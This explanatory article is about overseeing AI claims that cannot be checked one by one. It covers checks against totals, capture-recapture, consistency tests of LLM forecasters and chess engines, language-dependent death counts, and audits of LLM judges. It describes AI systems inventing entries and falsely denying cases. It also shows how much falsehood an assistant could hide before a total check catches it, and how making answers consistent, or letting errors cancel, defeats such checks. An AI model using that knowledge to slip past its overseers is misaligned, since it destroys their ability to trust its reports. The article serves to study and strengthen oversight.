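# Checking AI claims against totals when no single claim can be verified

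## What an aggregate check is and what a failed one proves

An aggregate check tests a whole set of claims against a rule, a total or another source, without verifying any one of them. Accountants do this when they reconcile a ledger with a bank balance, and statisticians have done it for decades with records of war deaths. Aggregate checks matter for AI because AI systems make claims faster than people can verify them, and sometimes make claims that people could not verify at all. No research field goes by this name. The methods come from software testing, survey statistics and counting wild animals.

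An overseer at a human-rights organisation might give an AI assistant a large archive of scanned newspapers and ask for every killing they report. The assistant returns a table of 600 killings, each with a date, a place, a number of dead and a party responsible. The obvious test is an item-level check, which means verifying one claim at a time, here by comparing each entry with its article. At twenty minutes an entry, that would take 200 hours, and the overseer would then know only whether the table matches the newspapers, not whether the newspapers were right. The witnesses who could confirm the reports may be dead or unwilling to talk.

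Anderson, Benítez and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets*, did much the same on a far larger scale. They ran 235,000 scanned articles about violence in Colombia through GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to produce a dataset of 78,685 violent events. Then they read 514 randomly chosen articles themselves. The model got the location right in 507 of them but the number of victims wrong in 53, or 10.3%. For four articles, the scanning software had produced unreadable text, and the model invented answers. If the error rate in the sample holds for the whole dataset, around 8,000 events have the wrong victim count, but the sample doesn't show which ones.

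### Why the right answer is missing

Such an overseer lacks ground truth, the correct answer against which a claim could be checked, usually because finding it for every claim would take too much work. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on supervising AI systems, treats as central the case where people could understand any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but can't spend that long on all of them. People who record war deaths already face this constraint. At the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which publishes a database of more than 500,000 deadly events, about 15 analysts with advanced degrees read the news reports and code the entries by hand. *Abstractive Event Analysis of Armed Conflicts* (Simon, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as slow, expensive and hard to extend to larger sources.

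Spending more money does not always make a claim possible to verify. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the examples of chess engines, which judge positions better than any human who could check them, and forecasts, which have no right answer until the date arrives. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicted a new crime, nobody will ever find out what the suspect would have done if released.

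A statement that everyone agrees is false may be a slip, a piece of role-play or a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The label depends on what the model believes and wants, and for current models those questions may have no settled answer. So an overseer who finds a false entry in the table still hasn't shown that the AI lied.

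### What to compare the claims with

Some checks compare claims with each other. The UCDP entry for a gun battle in Pakistan's Khyber agency in May 2014 lists two deaths on the government side, eight on the other side, and none among civilians or people of unknown status. These counts should add up to the total, and they do, since the lowest and highest estimates of the total are both ten. If an AI assistant recorded the same two and eight deaths but a total of 18, a program could flag the entry without reading the source article. UCDP runs automated consistency tests alongside its manual review.

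Other checks compare the claims with an outside total. Suppose the assistant lists 310 killings in one district in June, and the district's only morgue took in 120 bodies that month. The list could still be accurate, because families may have buried many of the dead themselves. A total is useful only if it counts the same thing as the claims, over the same area and dates, and someone has to confirm that match separately.

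The last comparison uses overlap with another list, where a list is any incomplete record of the members of a population. Suppose there are good grounds to think that a church's register of the dead includes about 30% of all killings in the region. Of 200 killings on the assistant's list, about 60 should also appear in the register. If only 20 do, the assistant may have invented entries, the newspapers and the church may cover different villages, or the overseer may have failed to recognise the same victim under two spellings.

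The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human-rights abuses, has used comparisons like this alongside language models. It helped build a public database of police misconduct files after a coalition sent requests to nearly 700 agencies in California. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), HRDAG data scientist Tarak Shah describes comparing the files with three state databases to find missing incidents. The comparison identified agencies that had probably sent only part of their records. It could not show whether the language models had read the files correctly. To check that, the team labelled a sample by hand, according to HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files*.

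### A failure proves that something is false

The logic is clearest when the claims break a rule that the true answers cannot break. Fluri and colleagues describe the general case, in which inputs that satisfy some relation P must have true answers that satisfy some relation Q. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake, whatever happens in the tournament. The violation alone does not show which of the two numbers to correct.

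This works even on a system that no human can grade. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. The engine scores a position from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). Rotating or mirroring the board changed its score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Anyone can tell that at least one of two different scores for the same position is wrong, though even a grandmaster may not know the correct score.

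The Colombian study's own text contains a small failure of this kind. Anderson and colleagues write that one filter reduced the articles to 107,445, that a further filter removed 59,380, and that deleting duplicates to keep one article per event left 78,685 events. But 107,445 minus 59,380 is 48,065, and deleting duplicates cannot raise that to 78,685. Something in the account is wrong, though we can't tell what from the subtraction alone. The duplicates made up 27% of the articles, and taking 27% from 107,445 leaves about 78,400, so 107,445 was most likely the count after both filters and the text presents the steps in the wrong order. If so, the error is harmless, and a reader who took the failed sum as a sign of fabrication would be badly mistaken.

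A failed check proves less when the total is itself an estimate, because the gap may come from chance or from an error in the total. The check can then raise a false alarm, failing even though the claims are true. An overseer who relies on totals has to decide in advance how many false alarms to accept.

A pass does not prove any claim true. An assistant that swaps the two sides in the Khyber battle, reporting eight soldiers and two militants dead, still gets a total of ten and passes. One that makes up the whole battle also passes if its numbers add up. Two sources can agree because of a shared error, as two models may when they read the same misprinted article. A pass is evidence only to the extent that false claims would probably have failed, and that depends on how hard the tester looked for failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures in the chess engine with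 a search that bred positions for inconsistency as with random positions.

### Estimating what neither list holds

Besides testing a list, overlap can be used to estimate a total that nobody has recorded. This method, called capture-recapture, estimates the size of a population, including members on no list, from how much incomplete lists overlap. Ecologists use it on animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

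Write n1 and n2 for the lengths of two lists, m for the number of members on both, and N for the unknown size of the population. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the second list should contain the same share of the first list as it does of the whole population:

m / n1 = n2 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the assistant's newspaper list has 200 killings and the church register has 150, with 60 on both. The register then contains 30% of the newspaper killings (60 of 200). If it also contains 30% of all killings, then 150 is 30% of the total, and the total is 500. Together the two lists contain 290 killings (200 + 150 − 60), so the estimate implies another 210 that are on neither list.

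With short lists the formula tends to come out too high. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide to the method, gives an example with lists of 10 and 8 that share 2 names, for an estimate of 40. One shared name fewer would have made it 80, and one more about 27, so bad luck pushes the answer up much further than good luck pulls it down. The statistician Douglas Chapman's version corrects for this:

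N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 32 for the short lists and 497 for the long ones, where the correction hardly matters. It also gives a finite answer when the lists have no one in common, while the simple formula divides by zero.

HRDAG sets out four assumptions behind the two-list estimate. The population does not change while the lists are compiled, every match between the lists is correct, every member of the population is equally likely to appear on a given list, and the lists are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a member's chance of being on the other. Records of killings rarely meet the last two assumptions, and dependence between the lists can ruin the estimate.

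Suppose again that 500 people were killed, 300 of them in towns and 200 in remote villages that neither the newspapers nor the church reach. In the towns, the newspapers report two thirds of the killings and the church independently records half. The lists have the same lengths as before, 200 and 150, but they share 100 names instead of 60. The formula gives 200 × 150 / 100 = 300, which is the correct total for the towns but leaves out everyone killed in the villages.

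The error range doesn't show that the estimate is wrong either. With the usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate, an overlap of 60 gives a 95% interval of roughly 417 to 577, which contains the true 500. An overlap of 100 gives a wrong estimate that looks more precise, with an interval of roughly 276 to 323.

In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) describe how dependence between lists arises. Lists that draw on the same sources, or on people who trust the same institutions, overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Lists whose compilers work in different regions or belong to rival parties overlap too little, which makes it too high. In their experience, most dependence lowers the estimate. Two language models given the same newspapers would be an obvious case of this kind of dependence.

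Their own example concerns people killed by police in the United States in 2003–2009 and 2011. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the Justice Department, had two lists: 1,681 killings appeared on both, 1,939 only on one and 1,704 only on the other. Assuming independence, the bureau estimated 7,427 killings in all. Lum and Ball replaced that assumption with a correction. In simplified form:

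number on neither list = θ × (only on list 1) × (only on list 2) / (on both)

Here θ is the odds ratio, a measure of dependence that equals 1 for independent lists. In the example of towns and villages, θ = 1 gives 50 unrecorded deaths and the true value, θ = 5, gives 250. Lum and Ball took plausible values of θ from homicide data in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, with at least three lists for each country, and estimated about 10,000 police killings. By the formula above, that corresponds to a θ of about 2.4. The higher figure is credible only if American police records depend on one another as wartime records abroad do. Lum and Ball assume this, and they note that the pattern was surprisingly stable across the five countries.

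The two American lists cannot show which value of θ is right, because every value fits the three observed counts equally well. The choice of θ is an assumption about the members on no list. The estimate needs this assumption, but the data cannot test it, and statisticians call it an identifying assumption. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that the problem is general, since models that fit the same data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. It advises publishing no estimate where nobody can justify the assumption from knowledge of the case. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) proposes a weaker assumption for that setting, but some untestable assumption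 always remains.

### Deciding which entries are the same person

Someone first has to work out the overlap m through record linkage, which means deciding which entries on different lists refer to the same person, error or action. This is hard for killings because names are misspelt, dates are off by a few days and many victims are recorded without a name. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains, in its part on matching, that HRDAG has software pick out likely pairs and score their similarity. People then judge a small subset, and the software updates its rules from their judgements. This repeats until the people are satisfied.

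Linkage can miss true matches or make false ones. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) points out that the overlap must then be inferred rather than observed. In the example with 60 shared names, missing 12 raises the estimate from 500 to 625, while adding 15 false matches instead lowers it to 400. HRDAG's guide says that more lists can help with dependence but not with bad matching. Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports a test on AI agents' logs in which inexact linkage spoiled the estimate with no sign of trouble in the output.

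The Colombian data show how much an estimated total can depend on the matching rule. Anderson and colleagues compared their events with those of Colombia's Center for Historical Memory, a public body that documents the conflict. Under a strict rule (all parties the same, locations within 20 km), 5.9% of their events matched one on the Center's list. Under a loose rule (some parties the same, within 40 km), 10.2% did. They did not estimate a total, with good reason, since the lists cover different years. If they had, the choice of rule alone would have changed the estimate by a factor of 1.7, because the estimate varies inversely with the overlap.

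Invented entries also distort the estimate. If the assistant adds 40 fictitious killings to its list of 200, none of them will be in the church register, so the overlap stays at 60 and the estimate rises from 500 to 600. Capture-recapture corrects for killings missing from the lists, but it assumes that every listed killing is real.

### How large a falsehood a total can reveal

For the simpler comparison with an outside total, suppose the assistant reads 10,000 police files and states whether each one records a particular problem, such as an injury in custody. Earlier research estimated the true rate at 10%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point (roughly, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth). An accurate assistant should therefore report about 1,000 cases. How many could it falsely deny before the shortfall became noticeable?

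By convention, the overseer raises the alarm when the reported rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 10%, which keeps false alarms to 5%. To trigger the alarm 80% of the time (80% power), false denials must move the rate a further 0.84 standard errors. The total shift is 2.8 points, or 280 false denials among 10,000 claims, so the assistant could hide more than a quarter of the real cases before the overseer had a good chance of noticing.

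More claims would not make the check more precise, because the uncertainty comes from the 10% benchmark. With 100,000 files, the same calculation gives 2,800 false denials. Only a better benchmark would help, and that means judging more files. At a rate of 10%, a random sample of 900 correctly judged files gives a standard error of 1 percentage point, and halving that error takes 3,600 files. The check also detects only the net error. If the assistant denies 280 real cases and invents 280 others, the rate it reports stays at 10%.

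If the overseer could verify individual files, about 106 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false denial. With 280 false denials among 10,000 answers, a randomly chosen answer has a 2.8% chance of being false. The chance that n random checks all miss is therefore 0.972 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at n = 106. Matching the 80% chance of detection that the test on the total gives would take 57 checks. Random checks would also identify a specific false answer whose file someone could investigate, while the total shows only a shortfall.

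An overseer who can verify even a hundred items should therefore do that first. Relying on a total makes sense only when nobody can verify the items, or when verifying each one takes far more work than reading a file. Both methods fail when falsehoods are rare. If ten of the 10,000 denials were false, the overseer would need about 2,600 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one, and those ten would move the reported rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

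## Language-model forecasts and death counts tested against each other

An overseer cannot spot-check even a hundred forecasts, because the outcomes aren't known yet. But the overseer can ask the model several related questions now and check whether its answers could all be right.

### Early tests on a chess engine and GPT-4

Besides turning the board, Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero against three other rules, each on 400,000 positions from a database of games. If White and Black swap positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. If the engine plays the move it rates best, its score should stay roughly the same. The score shifted by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of positions after a swap, 6.3% after a forced move and 19.5% after a recommended move. In one position from a master-level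 game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

The forecasting experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, and 380 questions about events that were mostly years away. There were four rules:

- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't happen add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** rewording a question does not change the answer.
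- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can only move one way, so the forecast number of people who have climbed Everest cannot fall between 2028 and 2032.
- **Bayes' rule:** the probability of A given B, times that of B, equals the probability of B given A, times that of A. Both products are the chance that A and B both happen.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. Both models are long out of date, so the rates are of historical interest.

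| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule looks worst partly because its score is the square root of the gap between the two products. A gap of 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, while a negation pair has to be off by 0.2 to count as one. Chance variation explains little of the paraphrase result, because asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it.

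Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model was no more consistent in general, since paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes failures did not improve.

### Putting a price on a contradiction

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this kind of test. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All had known outcomes from mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then turned them into logically related sets. For instance, from "Will P happen?" and "Will Q happen?", it wrote questions about both happening and about either happening. A model rated how relevant the questions were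 to each other, to avoid absurd combinations such as SpaceX's value given a good rice harvest in Sri Lanka. A further check rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended relation. The forecasters were language models with various prompts, and they answered every question separately.

The ten rules included negation and paraphrase. The conjunction rule limits the probability that two events both happen. If a ceasefire has a 70% chance and an election 60%, the chance of both must lie between 30% and 60%. It can't exceed the chance of the less likely event, and it must be at least 30% because the two chances add up to 130%. The conditional rule is stricter. If a ceasefire has a 50% chance, and an election has a 40% chance given a ceasefire, the chance of both must be exactly 20%.

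Paleka and colleagues measured violations of these different rules on one scale, the guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, that a bettor could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a probability of 0.6 and no ceasefire 0.5. These probabilities serve as the prices of two tickets, each of which pays 1 if its event happens. The bettor sells the forecaster one of each and collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket will win, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.10. If the prices added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

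Their actual score assumes a market in which prices move as the bettor trades, which makes the guaranteed profit smaller. For a forecast p of an event and q of its negation, it is:

score = −2 × ln( √(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q) )

The pair 0.6 and 0.5 scores about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failed check. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also has a sum that differs from 1 by 0.10, but it scores about 0.057. It is a worse contradiction because one answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the other a 1% chance. At the 0.01 threshold, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

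### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters whose forecasts allowed more arbitrage tended to have worse Brier scores. Across all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on those from news articles. For the conditional rule, it was 0.92 and 0.71.

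For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on one question set but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule less were, if anything, less accurate. Some of the overall correlation must also come from better models being better at everything, since error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't check consistency, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets.

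A forecaster that assigns 50% to every event uses no information about the events, yet it passes seven of the ten rules, including the negation and conjunction rules. This is why passing some rules reveals so little. The forecaster fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It also fails the three-event version of that rule and a rule that splits "P or Q" into "P" and "Q but not P". By the arbitrage score, those three rules were the best predictors of accuracy on the news questions, though the last predicted little on the other questions.

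No set of rules catches every bad forecaster. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its answers never contradict each other, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against it.

Their own experiment suggests that consistency still tracked accuracy among the models of 2026. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 related questions, in separate sessions, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. A bettor's guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked in nearly the same order by consistency as by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier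 scores were close together, from 0.197 to 0.216, and several models had training data from after the test dates, which may have helped their accuracy.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once instead of in separate sessions, the contradictions almost disappeared. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had models forecast all the outcomes of an event together, and every model's probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 1 in more than 99% of cases. Llama 4 Scout did as well on this as GPT-5, but on a sample of 100 events its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.020 for GPT-5. A model given related questions together can make its numbers add up whether or not they are right, and so could an AI system that was making up its answers. An overseer should therefore ask the questions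 in separate sessions with no shared memory.

Strong models now pass simple checks even when asked separately, at least on questions that come with all the relevant evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as news reports on whether a textile plant would close and the track records of the sources. He asked for the chance of closure directly. In separate sessions, he asked how likely it was that one source was careful, and how likely closure was if that source was careful or careless. In one example the correct answers are 0.258 for a careful source, then 0.114 and 0.374 for closure in the two cases. The direct answer should equal their weighted average:

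0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Every model gave the hidden alternatives probabilities that added up to within about 0.02 of 1. The models had more trouble matching the weighted average. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed it by an average of less than 2 percentage points, but four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, still contradicted themselves after Potash reworded the questions.

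Within every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the direct answer and the weighted average contradicted each other, the direct answer was usually closer to the truth for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the weighted average was usually closer for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

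### Making the forecasts agree

If contradictory forecasts tend to be less accurate, removing the contradictions might improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini by generating related questions, computing the consistent forecasts that a bettor would use to bet against the model's answers, and replacing the answers with those forecasts. The new forecasts followed the consistency rule used to correct them more closely, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

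Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate the difficulty using forecasts that give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These contradict each other, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, because 40% was already right.

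Yuan and colleagues tested several ways to fix contradictory forecasts, using GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from 2026. When GPT-5.1 was asked separately about an event and its negation, the sum of its two probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 22 percentage points (the root mean square). Making the smallest changes to the probabilities that removed all contradictions improved the Brier score by 2.8%. When GPT-5.1 was told to reconcile its own answers, it removed every contradiction but made the score 4.0% worse. The researchers also trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, which removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9.3%.

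The gain in accuracy came from the reasoning. Without it, the trained model improved the score by only 2.7%. When Yuan and colleagues dropped consistency as a training goal, the improvement was 9.7%, statistically no different from the 9.3% achieved with it, although many more contradictions remained. It may mainly be accuracy that improves consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts reduced the arbitrage against it. An overseer who has a model make its answers consistent before submitting them may therefore remove the contradictions that signal errors without correcting the errors themselves.

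### Checking forecasts against a published total

Another check needs only a total published later, not related questions. Suppose an AI system gives each of 200 districts a 30% chance of a deadly attack next year. The government later announces how many districts had one but doesn't name them. If the forecasts are right and the districts are independent, the expected number is 200 × 0.3 = 60. The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 6.5. A count of 85 is 3.9 standard deviations above the expected number, and one at least that high would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times. The forecasts were almost certainly too low. If the forecasts differ between districts, the expected number is the sum of the probabilities, and the variance is the sum of p × (1 − p).

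This test can reveal a bias that consistency rules miss. A model that overestimates the chance of every attack will predict too many in total, even if its answers never contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found signs of such a bias towards "yes". Averaging each forecast with the one implied by the model's probability for "no" brought the probabilities closer to the actual frequencies for four of five models.

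The calculation fails if the events depend on one another, as attacks in the same war do. Suppose each district's risk is 17.5% with a ceasefire and 42.5% without one, and a ceasefire is as likely as not. A forecast of 30% for every district is then correct, but the count will be around 35 or around 85, and hardly ever near 60. An overseer who assumed independence would raise a false alarm nearly every time. If every pair of events has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. With 200 events, a correlation of just 0.05 raises the standard deviation from 6.5 to about 21, and 85 is no longer surprising. The overseer can't work out the correlation from the total alone and has to estimate it from past years or from knowledge of the conflict.

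As with the police files, checking the total does not reveal errors that cancel out. If 60 districts have attacks, a forecaster that gives every district the national average probability of an attack still passes the check.

### Death counts that change with the language

Consistency checks also work on claims about the past. The number of people killed in an airstrike doesn't depend on the language of the question, so if the answers differ between languages, at least one is wrong. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, ran this check on GPT-3.5. They randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets from the UCDP database. For each airstrike, they gave the date and place and asked how many people died, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of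 the group attacked. They used GPT-3.5 to translate the questions and answers.

The Hebrew figure was lower than the Arabic one by 34% of their average, and the Turkish figure was lower than the Kurdish one by 33% of theirs, with standard errors of 11 and 12 percentage points. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), an earlier version of the paper, put the gap at 27%. The published gap of 34% means the Hebrew figure was about 29% below the Arabic one.

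GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Asked in Turkish about strikes on Kurdish targets, it often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave. Steinert and Kazenwadel report the frequency of such answers as 50 in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and 0 in Kurdish. They add that counting these answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap above 50%. The frequencies are most likely percentages, because 50 answers out of 2,500 could not have raised the gap that much.

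For the Israeli strikes, GPT-3.5's death tolls were probably too high in both languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found death tolls close to UCDP's. GPT-3.5's figures were well above these, though the lower Hebrew figures were closer. They think the model could not connect a particular strike with its death toll and supplied numbers from better-known attacks or running totals for a whole war. Comparing the two languages exposed the error, but it took an outside source to show that both answers were too high.

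The same comparison was impossible for the Turkish strikes, because only one of the 50 had a Turkish news report with a death toll. That report gave one death, while UCDP recorded five.

A small rerun on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed gaps in the same direction, though GPT-4 gave precise numbers less often. The study did not measure the size of any gap in models from 2025 or 2026. In a newer comparison, ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts about the Iran war and antisemitism in English and Persian. It analysed what the answers said about those subjects but did not test death counts.

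## AI judges: what their disagreements prove and their agreements hide

A model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and when two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. Overseers increasingly rely on comparisons between models by having one language model, the judge, grade the work of another. Judges are cheap and fast, but an overseer who lacks the correct answers also lacks the correct grades to check the judge against. A second judge can check the first, but its grades need checking too.

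### What two judges' disagreements prove

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes an alarm that works without an answer key. The overseer sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if the judges' grades prove that at least one judge falls below it.

The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. In each one, a judge reads two chatbots' answers to a question and picks the better one or calls a tie. One judge was GPT-4 and the other was a vote among the benchmark's authors. They disagreed on nine comparisons. At least one judge was wrong each time, so they made at least nine errors in total, and one of them made at least five. That judge was right at most 80% of the time, but we can't tell from the counts which one it was.

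The alarm in the paper instead requires each judge to be right more than half the time on every label, meaning the comparisons where a is truly better, those where b is, and the true ties. A program goes through all 351 possible combinations of a's, b's and ties in the answer key and works out how many grades each judge could have got right. For instance, the authors chose b only ten times, so if all 25 correct answers were b, they would have got at most ten right. If no combination lets both judges meet the requirement, at least one of them fails it.

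Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no combination does so for these 25 comparisons, but a check by hand shows this is wrong. The table compares the published counts with a possible answer key of 6 a's, 14 b's and 5 ties.

| Authors' grade | GPT-4's grade | Comparisons | Possible correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | b | 6 | b in four, tie in two |
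| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

With this key, the authors correctly labeled 5 of the 6 a's, 10 of the 14 b's and all 5 ties. GPT-4 correctly labeled 4 of the 6 a's, all 14 b's and 3 of the 5 ties. Both judges were right at least 60% of the time on every label, so the alarm should not go off.

A month later, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) used the same example and reported that the alarm goes off for any requirement above 46%. The same key refutes that claim too. The second paper also lists the 25 grades individually, and they don't match the earlier counts, since the judges now disagree on 11 comparisons. The claim also fails on these grades, because a key with 6 a's, 16 b's and 3 ties would put both judges above 60% on every label.

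The method itself is sound, and with the counts in the table it gives a valid alarm at a higher threshold. Suppose both judges were right more than two thirds of the time on every label. GPT-4 chose a only four times, so there can be at most five true a's, because four out of six is exactly two thirds. The authors chose b ten times, which allows at most 14 true b's, and GPT-4 called three ties, which allows at most four true ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one judge was right no more than two thirds of the time on some label. The alarm can't go off at any lower threshold, because a key with 6 a's, 15 b's and 4 ties lets both judges be right at least two thirds of the time on every label.

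This example has an answer key based on human experts' votes. By that key, GPT-4 recognised only one of seven ties, and the authors recognised only one of the four cases where a was better. Both judges therefore fell below 50% on a label, even though the counts couldn't prove it. Together they made 21 errors, more than twice the nine that could be proved. The logic guarantees that the alarm has no false positives, but only if the calculation is correct.

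Comparing the judges item by item can reveal errors that their totals don't. Suppose two judges each assess the same 20 comparisons, and each chooses answer A ten times and calls ten ties. Based on their totals, both could be perfect. But if they never agree, at least one of them is wrong on every comparison, so they made at least 20 errors between them. The proof also assumes that every comparison has a correct answer. Human experts agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, so some of the comparisons judges disagree on may not have one.

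When two judges agree on everything, no alarm of this kind can go off, because both might be right.

### How often two models accept the same falsehood

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the errors that agreement hides. They speak of false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Write p1 and p2 for the share of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then:

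false agreement = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%. Halving the correlation would lower this to 6.4%, while halving both error rates instead would lower it to 3.7%. A more accurate second judge can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more independent one.

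Two AI judges can't both accept a false claim more often than the more accurate judge does alone, but their individual error rates don't determine how often they both do. Two judges that accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and ten times as many, 5%, if the less accurate judge makes every error the other makes.

### A minimum that needs no answer key

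An overseer who doesn't know which claims are false can't use the formula. Gorbett and colleagues instead extend the negation rule, which earlier work applied to single models, to two models at once. They pair each claim with an opposite so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Each model judges both claims separately. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the overseer can't tell which one that is. The share of pairs in which this happens is the consistency floor, a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

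Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of these ten, both models also accept the true claim. An overseer who doesn't know which claims are true can count those six and conclude that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs. In the other four, at least one model rejected the true claim, so the overseer has no proof of a shared error.

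The overseer can't get a higher minimum from the same answers, however clever the analysis. For any pair of claims, there are only three possibilities:

- Both models accept both claims. They share an error whichever claim is false.
- Both models accept exactly one claim in common. They share an error if that claim is false and none if it is true, and their answers look the same either way.
- The models accept no claim in common. They have no false agreement on this pair.

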